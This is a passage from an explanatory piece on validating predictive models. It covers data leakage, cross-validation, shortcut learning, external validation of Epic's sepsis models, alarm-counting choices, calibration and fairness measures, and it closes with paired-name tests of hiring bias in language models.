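| Replacing each category with its average outcome, before the split | 2.4 | 2.1 |
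| Choosing the inputs before the split | 1.9 | 0.1, or 1.8 with many inputs and few cases |
| Copies of test cases in the training set | 1.5 | 1.3 to 2.6 |
| Putting inputs on a common scale before the split | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Filling gaps with the middle value before the split | −0.1 | Not reported |

To see why the first row is the worst, suppose the lender replaces each postcode with the share of borrowers there who defaulted. If a postcode has only two borrowers and one is in the test set, her own outcome makes up half of the number the model receives for her. Sharma used a meaningless category, and this leak still added 5.9 points when each category had about two cases, compared with 0.6 when each had fifty.

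Some effects were much larger than the averages. On several of Sharma's datasets, a model already scored about 0.99 without leakage, so leakage had little room to raise the score. On a survey about extramarital affairs, where the score without leakage was 0.70, the same leak added almost 10 points. The effect also depends on the type of model. Copies of test cases raised random forests' scores by 2.6 points but logistic regression's by only 0.7, because a random forest can memorise individual cases.

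Filling in missing values looks harmless in the table but was disastrous in the civil-war paper. Sharma removed a fifth of the values and filled them in without using the outcome, whereas the political scientists filled in nearly everything and used the outcome to do it. A validator should therefore check whether each step could have used the test cases' outcomes. A step that couldn't is still technically wrong but probably did little damage, at least with ordinary tabular data and a random split.

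### The validator's procedure

She starts by rebuilding the split from the raw records, using the developer's code, and checking that she gets the same training, tuning and test sets and the same test score. If she can't, there is no point in going further until the developer explains why. She then searches for leakage:

| What to look for | Example at the lender | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | A loan that staff entered twice when they changed computer systems | Compare rows across the split, ignoring reference numbers |
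| The same person on both sides | A customer with two loans in the training set and one in the test set | Match names, birth dates and addresses |
| Information from the future | An income figure that staff updated after the borrower fell behind | Compare the date of each value with the date of the loan decision |
| Inputs that encode the outcome | The number of calls from the debt collection team | Predict defaults from each input alone, and question any that does nearly as well as the whole model |

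No program can do all of the checking for overfitting and leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. That column is accurate and has no missing values, so only someone who thinks about what it means will object to it. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that developers answer 21 questions, arguing that each input is legitimate and that the test set is separate from the training data. A validator can ask for these answers too, but can't check them without the code and data.

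Next she repeats the developer's cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, she divides the data into five parts, keeping each customer's loans together in one part. She trains on four parts, tests on the fifth, and rotates until each part has served as the test. In each round, she must prepare the data using only the four training parts. This includes choosing inputs and settings, filling gaps, replacing postcodes with default rates and creating artificial cases. Developers who have few defaulters often make more by blending pairs of real ones. If they do this before splitting the data, some of the artificial defaulters in the training set are partly made from defaulters in the test set. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) recounts how researchers found that this inflated test accuracy on medical data about births.

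The margin of error around a cross-validated score is usually too narrow, because the five rounds share most of their training data. Roth found that intervals meant to contain the true AUROC 95% of the time did so only 55% of the time. Some of the shortfall must come from error in the "true" value, which Roth had to estimate from a held-back half of each dataset. Analysts normally base the margin on the standard deviation of the five scores divided by √5, but when Roth left out the division, the figure rose from 55% to 87%. If the lender's five scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, this correction widens the margin from about ±0.018 to ±0.039.

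Next, the validator tests the model on a later period. The validator might train it on loans from 2019 to 2022 and test it on loans from 2023, as the lender will always be predicting the future from the past. A random split mixes the years and can hide a dependence on conditions that have since changed. Roth found that random splits overstated AUROC by 0.023 on average in 14 datasets with real dates, but the overstatement occurred in only 8 of them. In a dataset on credit card fraud, the overstatement was 0.12 for a sample of 20,000 transactions and 0.013 for all 284,000. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one model. Roth also compared training sets of equal size, and the validator should do the same, because otherwise a model may look worse on later loans merely because it had fewer loans to learn from.

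Perturbing the inputs is quicker because it doesn't require outcomes. Sudjianto and Zhang say a bank's validator should test, among other things, whether a model is robust to noisy inputs. The validator could change every applicant's income at random by up to 2% and score everyone again. If 6% of the lender's decisions flip, compared with 1% for a logistic regression, the model has probably fitted its decision boundaries to individual borrowers. This test only detects models whose decisions change when inputs change slightly. It would miss the uneven-income rule, because changing an uneven income by 2% leaves it uneven.

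Finally, she asks how many times the developer used the test set. The lender claims that no more than 15% of decisions are wrong, and the model gets 13% of the 1,500 test loans wrong, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If the developer tested one version, 13% is a fair estimate of the true error rate. If the developer tested 20 equally good versions and kept the best, the expected true error rate is up to 14.6%, and with 100 versions it is up to 15.2%, which is over the limit. These are worst cases because they assume that the versions make independent errors. The effect is larger for small groups. The test set would contain about 75 self-employed borrowers, and picking the best of 20 versions by their results for that group could make its error rate look 7 points too low. If the developer kept no count, the validator should treat the test set as a second tuning set and ask for new loans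 to test the model on.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

A model can pass all these checks and still get the right answers through shortcut learning, which means relying on something that accompanies the right answer in the data but has no real connection with it. Chest X-rays offer plenty of shortcuts, because they often contain lettering or small metal markers whose style varies between hospitals.

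Suppose a developer wants to detect pneumonia and pools 1,000 X-rays from an emergency hospital, where 300 patients have it, with 1,000 from a screening clinic, where 20 do. A model that uses only the marker on the hospital's X-rays, and nothing about the lungs, could give every hospital image a high score and every clinic image a low one. Its AUROC would be 0.76. A search for leakage would find nothing, because there are no duplicates, no patient appears twice, and the marker will still be there when doctors use the model. A random test set would contain the same mix of images, so the AUROC would be about the same and there would be no generalisation gap.

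Kapoor and Narayanan cite a similar case from practice. A 2018 study by Zech and colleagues found that models trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did not carry over to another's, because of subtle differences in how the hospitals produce their images. A validator can look for shortcuts before she has any new data. She can calculate the AUROC for each hospital separately, which for the imaginary model would be 0.5 in both. She can cover the markers and score the images again. She can also black out the lungs and check whether the model still detects pneumonia, which would mean it is using other parts of the image.

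These tests are necessary because of underspecification, which means that the same data and training procedure can produce different models that look equally good. The developer of the X-ray model could train the same network five times, changing only the random numbers it starts from. All five copies might have an AUROC of 0.90 on the pooled test set. With the markers covered, one might drop to 0.88 and another to 0.70, because the first relied mostly on the lungs and the second mostly on the markers. Both methods work on the pooled test set, so a normal test wouldn't reveal the problem to a developer who happened to keep the second copy.

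The random seed can affect results even on ordinary tabular data. When Roth changed only the seed, the result of a comparison between two algorithms reversed about 10% of the time. This is a good reason to ask the developer for several retrained copies of a model, not just the one up for approval. If the copies agree on the test set but disagree once the validator alters the cases, or if they give the same patient very different scores, the evidence for the chosen copy is weaker than its test score suggests.

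### Faults that the test data share

All of these checks compare the model with the developer's records, so none can find a mistake that is present throughout those records. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project was such a mistake.

The lender could have a more ordinary version of the same problem. Say its software marks a loan as defaulted whenever a direct debit fails twice, and this often happens to customers who have just moved to another bank. The model will learn that people who switch banks are bad risks. That rule will hold in the training set, in every round of cross-validation, among the 2023 loans and in any new batch from the same software, so the validator will measure a small gap and a good score. To find the fault, she has to look outside the dataset, for example by pulling the files on 100 loans marked as defaulted and checking how many of the borrowers had really stopped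 paying.

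## Testing the model where it will be used

If a second lender with accurate default records ran the first lender's model on its own loans, it would soon see repeated false alarms caused by the rule about customers who switch banks. Researchers call this external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a place, population or period that the developer didn't use to build it. It can reveal a mistake that affects all of the developer's records, as long as the new records don't share it. It also gives the deployer an error rate for the cases the model will handle.

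The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the most thoroughly tested examples. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment makes patients more likely to survive. Epic Systems, which had 41% of the inpatient market for electronic health records in 2025, offers the model to hospitals. The model uses each patient's records to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and staff get an alarm when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

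### Version 1 fell short of its developer's figures

Epic built the first version on data from three health systems, released it in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled independent tests covering about 923,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results for individual hospitals ran from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72, all below Epic's reported range. The pooled data is narrower than its size suggests, because two of the three studies come from the University of Michigan and cover overlapping years, and the third covers nine hospitals in one network.

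In the first of the Michigan studies, from 2021, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospital stays that involved sepsis, or 67%, while raising alarms on 18% of all stays, according to the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the way Epic had defined sepsis. He said Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on those labels learns to predict when doctors will act. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had measured something else. This is the same problem as the lender's direct debits, and Epic could not have found it by testing on more records with the same labels.

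The model's inputs made matters worse, because they included antibiotic orders. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, calculated the AUROC three times on 77,582 Michigan stays, each time discarding more of the later scores:

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
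| Scores before staff had also ordered any test or treatment for it | 0.47 |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered something before the patient met the criteria. An alarm after that point warns them of something they already suspect. Unlike most leaked data, these orders are available when the hospital uses the model, so a check for leakage might not flag them. Some of the fall to 0.47 may have occurred because earlier scores are based on fewer test results. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and reported benefits for patients.

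Epic's models do not always perform much worse than the company reported. Patel and colleagues pooled seven studies of the company's deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, and got 0.79, compared with 0.80 at Epic's own three sites.

### Version 2 did better, after local tuning

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

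| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

External results are not always worse than the developer's. Epic, the developer, had reported 0.83 to 0.86, and two of the four systems had results above 0.86. Version 1, which Wong and colleagues ran on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

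All four systems had tuned version 2 on their own historical records before the test. The test used later patients from the same systems, so it was a fair check on new cases but not on new sites. The results reflect both Epic's design and the local tuning, and Wong and colleagues say they can't comment on how the model performs without the tuning. The study therefore gives a hospital that skips the tuning no basis for expecting 0.92.

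Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the 60% figure also excludes anyone who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

### Counting patients or counting alarms

These results treat each visit as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, or almost 700 in a week. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) showed how much such results depend on the way researchers summarize those scores. They ran the untuned version 2 on 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, 1,049 of which involved sepsis.

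| What they counted | AUROC | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One score per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Every prediction | 0.62 | 4% |
| Every prediction, with alarms muted for eight hours after each alarm | 0.53 | Not reported |

The first row uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or in the whole stay if sepsis never began. The second uses the highest score from the previous two hours, taken at each hour of the stay, to test whether sepsis began in the next eight.

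Suppose a patient develops sepsis at noon on Thursday, after the model raised two alarms on Wednesday and two more on Thursday, at 3 a.m. and 10 a.m. Counting per patient includes only the last eight hours before sepsis, so the model is credited with detecting her case and the three earlier alarms are ignored. Counting per prediction gives three false alarms and one correct one. If the hospital mutes alarms for eight hours after each one, the 3 a.m. alarm silences the one at 10 a.m., leaving three false alarms and a missed case. Tuttle and colleagues think this happened often, because patients who go on to develop sepsis tend to set off alarms early.

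The per-patient figure also overstates the model's performance because patients without sepsis went home quickly. Half of them left within 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm, while the median stay for patients with sepsis was 6.8 days.

Counting predictions comes closer to what a nurse experiences, which at Tufts would have been 24 false alarms for every correct one. But it can be too harsh. The 3 a.m. alarm counts as a mistake because it was nine hours early, although it might have usefully prompted a nurse to watch the patient more closely. The result also depends heavily on how far ahead the researchers look. In the four-system study, staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alarms to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, but only four to eight to find one who developed it at any time during the stay.

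The Tufts figure of 0.62 is unusually low even for this way of counting. Wong and colleagues, whose model was tuned, got 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions that looked 12 hours ahead. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results, which leaves out the model's ability to identify the first hours as the riskiest. The low figure therefore does not show that version 2 is close to useless.

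The validator should choose the count that matches what staff will do when an alarm sounds. If the first alarm puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of her stay, the validator should count patients. If every alarm sends a nurse to the bedside, the validator should count alarms, applying whatever muting the hospital plans to use. The written claim should state which count was used, because otherwise a vendor could accurately quote 0.86 and a critic 0.53 for the same model.

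### The same model where sepsis is rarer

The share of correct alarms also depends on how common sepsis is, just as the lender's depended on how many borrowers default. At Tufts, counting patients, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. If those two figures stayed the same in three hospitals with 10,000 patients each, the results would be:

| Patients with sepsis | Cases caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
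|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 62 | 1,228 | 5% |
| 330 (3.3%) | 205 | 1,199 | 15% |
| 700 (7%) | 434 | 1,153 | 27% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes across the three hospitals, because nearly everyone in each is free of sepsis, but the number of cases to catch does. This explains why, in the four-system results, MetroHealth had the best AUROC, yet a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

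The calculation is reliable only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and often they don't. Among Tufts patients over 69, 7.0% had sepsis, so going by the table, 27% of alarms should have been correct, but only 13.7% were. Many older patients without sepsis also have abnormal readings, which is probably why specificity in this group fell to 67.8%. A validator can use the calculation to reject a model, for instance at a small hospital where sepsis is rare, but has to measure sensitivity and specificity locally before accepting one.

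### How to run a local study

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that a careful hospital might copy. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, was considering version 2 of the sepsis model. The group trained it on about 250,000 of its own patient visits from early 2023, then ran it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024.

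The run was silent, meaning that the computer stored the scores but did not show them to clinicians. Live alarms can distort the evidence in two ways. A doctor who sees one may order a blood culture and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the patient is more likely to be counted as having it. Or the doctor may treat the patient so promptly that sepsis never develops, and a useful alarm is counted as false. The four health systems in the earlier study kept their alarms live throughout because they relied on them for patient care. Wong and colleagues checked for distortion by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch to version 2 and found no significant change. This is reassuring, but the comparison would not reveal two errors that cancelled out. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how hospitals oversee AI, notes that researchers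 use different terms for silent runs, report them differently and have no formal guidance to follow.

Next, the hospital has to define the outcome. Dutta and colleagues used three established definitions of sepsis on the same patients and the same scores. For each definition they picked the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms:

| Definition and its usual purpose | Cases | AUROC | Alarms correct at its own best-balanced threshold |
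|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, for research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1, for Medicare's quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The definition with the best AUROC did not have the most accurate alarms, mainly because fewer than half as many patients met it as met Sepsis-3. The researchers also checked their computer queries against 35 randomly chosen patient records, which takes little work and can catch errors in how the software applies a definition.

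Even a correctly programmed definition may put the start of sepsis too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Mass General Brigham, the median warning came 3.4 hours before the patient met that definition, at the best-balanced threshold. Eight cases are too few to be conclusive, but a hospital could ask its own doctors when they would start antibiotics before it counts a model's warnings as early.

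The size of the study depends mainly on how many sepsis cases it needs, because they are scarce. If a hospital expects a sensitivity of about 60% and wants to measure it to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, it needs 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96/0.05)², or about 369 cases. At a prevalence of 3.3%, that means roughly 11,200 visits. A large hospital might collect them in a few months, but a small one may have to pool data with nearby hospitals. Any subgroup that a hospital wants to check separately needs a similar number of cases.

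The next step is to check calibration, or how closely the model's scores match actual risk. Epic's scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. At Mass General Brigham, the share of flagged patients with sepsis never rose above 50%, however high the researchers set the threshold. When they treated the scores as probabilities, the average gap between predicted and actual risk was five percentage points, a large error when only 2.9% of patients have the condition. The hospital can group past patients by score and record how many in each group developed sepsis. That gives doctors a meaningful risk for each score and managers a basis for choosing a threshold. Borrowing a threshold from another hospital is risky. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

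The choice of threshold also affects staff workload. With a threshold of 9, the model at Mass General Brigham identified 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all visits, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis.

Finally, the validator compares the model with what staff already knew by repeating the test that version 1 failed. When Dutta and colleagues discarded every score that came after a doctor had ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. When they kept only the scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. In the four-system study, it fell by no more than 0.03 when Wong and colleagues used the earliest sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis as the cutoff. Version 2 therefore seems to pick up some signs of sepsis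 before doctors do, which version 1 at Michigan did not.

This comparison can count correct alarms as false. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff eventually took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis every doctor missed would count as healthy, so an alarm for that patient would count as false, even though such alarms are the most valuable kind. The validator could ask doctors to read the files of 100 patients whose alarms were counted as false and judge whether any of those patients should have been treated.

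### How rarely researchers test models elsewhere

Most medical models are never tested at a new site. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict when intensive-care patients will get worse. Only 84 (14.7%) included a test at a new hospital, though the share has been rising. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies and found 17 that tested a model in another region or institution, four that used a fully independent group of patients and 12 that checked calibration. In *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models* (2025), 21.6% of models had external validation, all of which used traditional statistics, not machine learning.

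When researchers test an intensive-care model elsewhere, its AUROC falls by 0.037 on average, according to Rockenschaub and colleagues. The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in about half of cases, and by 0.391 in the worst, but it rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The new hospital probably doesn't explain all of the average fall. Where a study had tried several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that did best on the developer's data, so luck had probably inflated some of the starting scores.

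External validation often relies on the same well-known data. Two public American databases, MIMIC and eICU, appeared in 83% of the externally validated studies, and 43% used no other data. If a model trained on one of these databases also works on the other, that is weak evidence that it will work in a district hospital in another country.

*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies of sepsis models and found a high average AUROC of 0.913. It also estimated that a comparable model's AUROC in a new setting would probably fall between 0.660 and 0.983. A hospital can therefore predict very little about how well a model will perform there from the published average alone.

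### Accuracy is not yet benefit

An excellent local result shows only that the model's scores are accurate. For patients to benefit, staff have to notice the alarm and do something they would not otherwise have done, and the benefit has to outweigh the harm from false alarms. Unnecessary antibiotics can harm patients, and a nurse who answers 24 false alarms has less time for other patients. Researchers seldom measure these effects. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found measures of workflow or process in only 13 of the 275 publications they examined.

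Comparing death rates before and after a hospital introduces a model is an unreliable way to test it. Dutta and colleagues discuss one such study of the Epic model, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. They point out that the study identified sepsis from billing codes and that staff looking for sepsis may diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital used to record 100 sepsis patients a year, of whom 20 died. Once the model's alarms are in use, the hospital also diagnoses 50 mild cases that it would previously have missed, and one of those patients dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the alarms have prevented no deaths.

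A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides which patients or wards get the alarms, so everything else should be about equal. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues that developers should treat a medical model like any other treatment, with silent runs as preparation and trials as the real test. But to detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 9% with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, a trial needs about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group. The total of 27,000 is more than three times as many as the four health systems recorded between them. Researchers can instead measure something that changes more readily, such as the time until patients get antibiotics, but then they have to assume that faster treatment saved lives.

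Some researchers doubt that conventional trials suit models. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026), such trials take too long and assume a fixed treatment, whereas developers keep updating their models. The paper recommends trials whose design can change as they run, but it still distinguishes evidence that a model improves outcomes from routine tracking of its accuracy. A hospital group that has already decided to switch the alarms on can cheaply gather some evidence about outcomes by introducing them ward by ward, in random order, and comparing the wards that have them with those still waiting.

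## Checking for bias between groups

A model can perform well overall at a new site and still work badly for one group of people. The sepsis model at Tufts, for example, was much more prone to false alarms among older patients. A validator who finds such a gap needs to know its cause, because the remedy depends on it.

Sometimes the developer had too few cases from the group. Only 5% of the lender's borrowers were self-employed, and with more of them in the training data the model might not have learned the uneven-income rule. Sometimes the records are wrong more often for one group. If recent immigrants switch banks a lot, the lender's software will mark many of them as defaulters, and collecting more of the same records will only repeat the mistake. A developer can also train a model to predict a stand-in for what the deployer wants to know. Even accurate scores can lead to unfair decisions.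 If the lender phones flagged applicants during office hours and refuses anyone who doesn't answer, it will probably refuse too many shift workers.

### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

Stand-ins are hard to spot because every number in the data can be correct. US health systems use risk models to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial model on the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for this extra care. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to be put forward.

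The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The model predicted the next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A validator who compared predicted with actual costs would therefore have passed the model. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to get, and that distrust or doctors' attitudes may also reduce how much care Black patients receive. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but this did not prevent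 the problem.

To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted:

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
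| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model in the bottom row is worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, so whether it is less accurate depends on which patients the programme is meant to find.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the predicted outcome to a mixture of cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

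### Three measures that conflict

To check for bias between groups, a validator has to decide what should be equal across them. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out the main options. Under equal selection rates, the model flags the same share of each group. Under equal error rates, groups have the same false positive rate and the same sensitivity. Under equal predictive value, a flag is equally likely to be correct in every group.

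If the groups' base rates differ, meaning that the outcome is more common in one of them, an imperfect model can't have both equal error rates and equal predictive value. To see why, take a group of N borrowers in which a share p will default. The model catches sensitivity × p × N defaulters. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Multiplying these gives the number of good borrowers that the model flags, and dividing by the total number of good borrowers, (1 − p) × N, gives:

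false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If PPV and sensitivity are the same in two groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ. Suppose a lender to people with poor credit has two groups of 1,000 borrowers, and its model has a predictive value of 70% and a sensitivity of 60% in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 300 | 120 |
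| Good borrowers flagged | 129 | 51 |
| False positive rate | 26% | 6% |
| Selection rate (all flagged) | 43% | 17% |

A borrower who would repay is four times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B, although flagged borrowers are equally likely to default in both groups. The lender could lower group A's false positive rate to 6% and keep the predictive value at 70%, but it would then catch only 15% of that group's defaulters. Better data may reduce the conflict between equal false positive rates and equal predictive values, but only perfect prediction or equal default rates would remove it.

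### Which measure should give way

The best-known dispute over this concerned COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased after finding that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that high-risk ratings were about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Flores and colleagues also criticised ProPublica. They argued that the right test was calibration, meaning that the same score should correspond to the same risk of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and that COMPAS passed it.

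In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed that, because these rates differed, any score with the property Northpointe cited would produce some imbalance of the kind ProPublica had found. Although Northpointe and ProPublica agreed on most of the numbers, they disagreed about which ones to judge the score by.

Chouldechova also calculated the effect of this imbalance when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty. If the rating adds 12 months to a sentence, and the false positive rates are the same as for the borrowers, 26% in group A and 6% in group B, then among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A would serve an average of 2.3 months more than those in group B.

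Equal selection rates have supporters too, mainly in employment. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Chouldechova accepts that equal selection rates suit hiring and college admissions but finds them hard to justify for predicting crime.

Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that comparing error rates or predictive values between groups takes the recorded outcome as the truth. If police officers are quicker to accuse minorities of breaking parole, a model can score equally well for both groups on either measure and still preserve the officers' bias. Loftus and colleagues would rather ask whether a person's result would have been the same if he had belonged to another group. Answering that requires assumptions about cause and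 effect that can't be settled from the data alone.

The right measure depends on how the model is used, and the harm at stake usually narrows the choice. If a flag leads to a penalty or refusal, the people wronged are those flagged by mistake, so the false positive rate should take priority. If a high score leads to help, as in the care programme, it makes more sense to compare how much help people with the same score need in each group. The deployer should choose the measure and state it in the written claim, and the validator should report the other measures too, so that everybody can see the trade-offs.

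### How to run the audit

The validator chooses the groups and the main measure before she sees any results. If she makes 20 independent comparisons and no real differences exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. An auditor can more easily get away with the opposite abuse, which is to try several datasets or versions of a model and publish the one with the smallest gaps between groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call this "discrimination-hacking" in *Auditing the Audits*.

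Next she needs to know which group each borrower belongs to, and the lender may have no record of this. The lender can ask borrowers and keep their answers from the staff who decide on loans, or it can estimate membership from names and addresses. Estimates tend to make gaps between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the estimate puts a random 20% of each in the wrong one, a real gap of 10 points will appear as 6, because a fifth of each estimated group belongs to the other.

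Every gap also needs a margin of error. Suppose the test includes 100 defaulters from each of two groups, and the model catches 65 in one and 60 in the other. The standard error of the gap is √(0.65 × 0.35/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100), or 6.8 points, so the 95% interval is 5 points plus or minus 13. The model could be 18 points better at catching defaulters in the first group, or 8 points worse. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 720 defaulters in each group, or 7,200 borrowers in each if 10% default. Larger gaps show up in smaller samples. The uneven-income rule left the lender's model with an 18-point gap in error rates between self-employed and salaried borrowers. The margin of error on that gap is 13 points, so even 50 self-employed borrowers were enough to detect it.

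When a test is small, finding "no significant difference" between groups is weak evidence that there is no gap. The validator should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, and clear the model only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below that size.

The validator also has to check combinations of groups. Suppose a hiring model selects 60 of 100 White men, 40 of 100 White women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, White applicants and Black applicants, so checking sex and race separately would miss the differences between the combinations. Each combination contains fewer people than the groups it comes from, so the validator may need several years of records to measure its selection rate.

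If she finds a gap, she looks for another model that is about as accurate but has smaller gaps, known in US law as a less discriminatory alternative. The lender already has one, the version without the uneven-income rule, which closes the gap but makes three more mistakes in 1,000. She may find others by dropping an input, retraining with a different random seed or, as in the care programme, predicting a different outcome.

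Picking the version with the smallest gap between groups can overfit, just as picking the one with the best score can, so the validator should measure the chosen version again on new cases.

### Changing only the name

The validator can also run a paired test on a language model that reads job applications. She makes two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name, pronouns or some other sign of group membership, and asks the model about each copy separately. The qualifications are identical, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from what she changed. She doesn't need data on how the applicants would have performed in the job.

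Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 such pairs each and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, invited only the applicant with a White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with a Black-sounding name in 443. The difference, 2.1% of all pairs, is slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier experiment found among large US employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and most of the newer models also favoured women.

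Other researchers have found bias in the opposite direction, or none. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women of six ethnic groups. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the wording of the résumés also differed, with words like "decisive" in the men's versions and "empathetic" in the women's. In a smaller test, the researchers gave four models résumés with the same wording for men and women. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the models when they were acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were acting as a senior expert.

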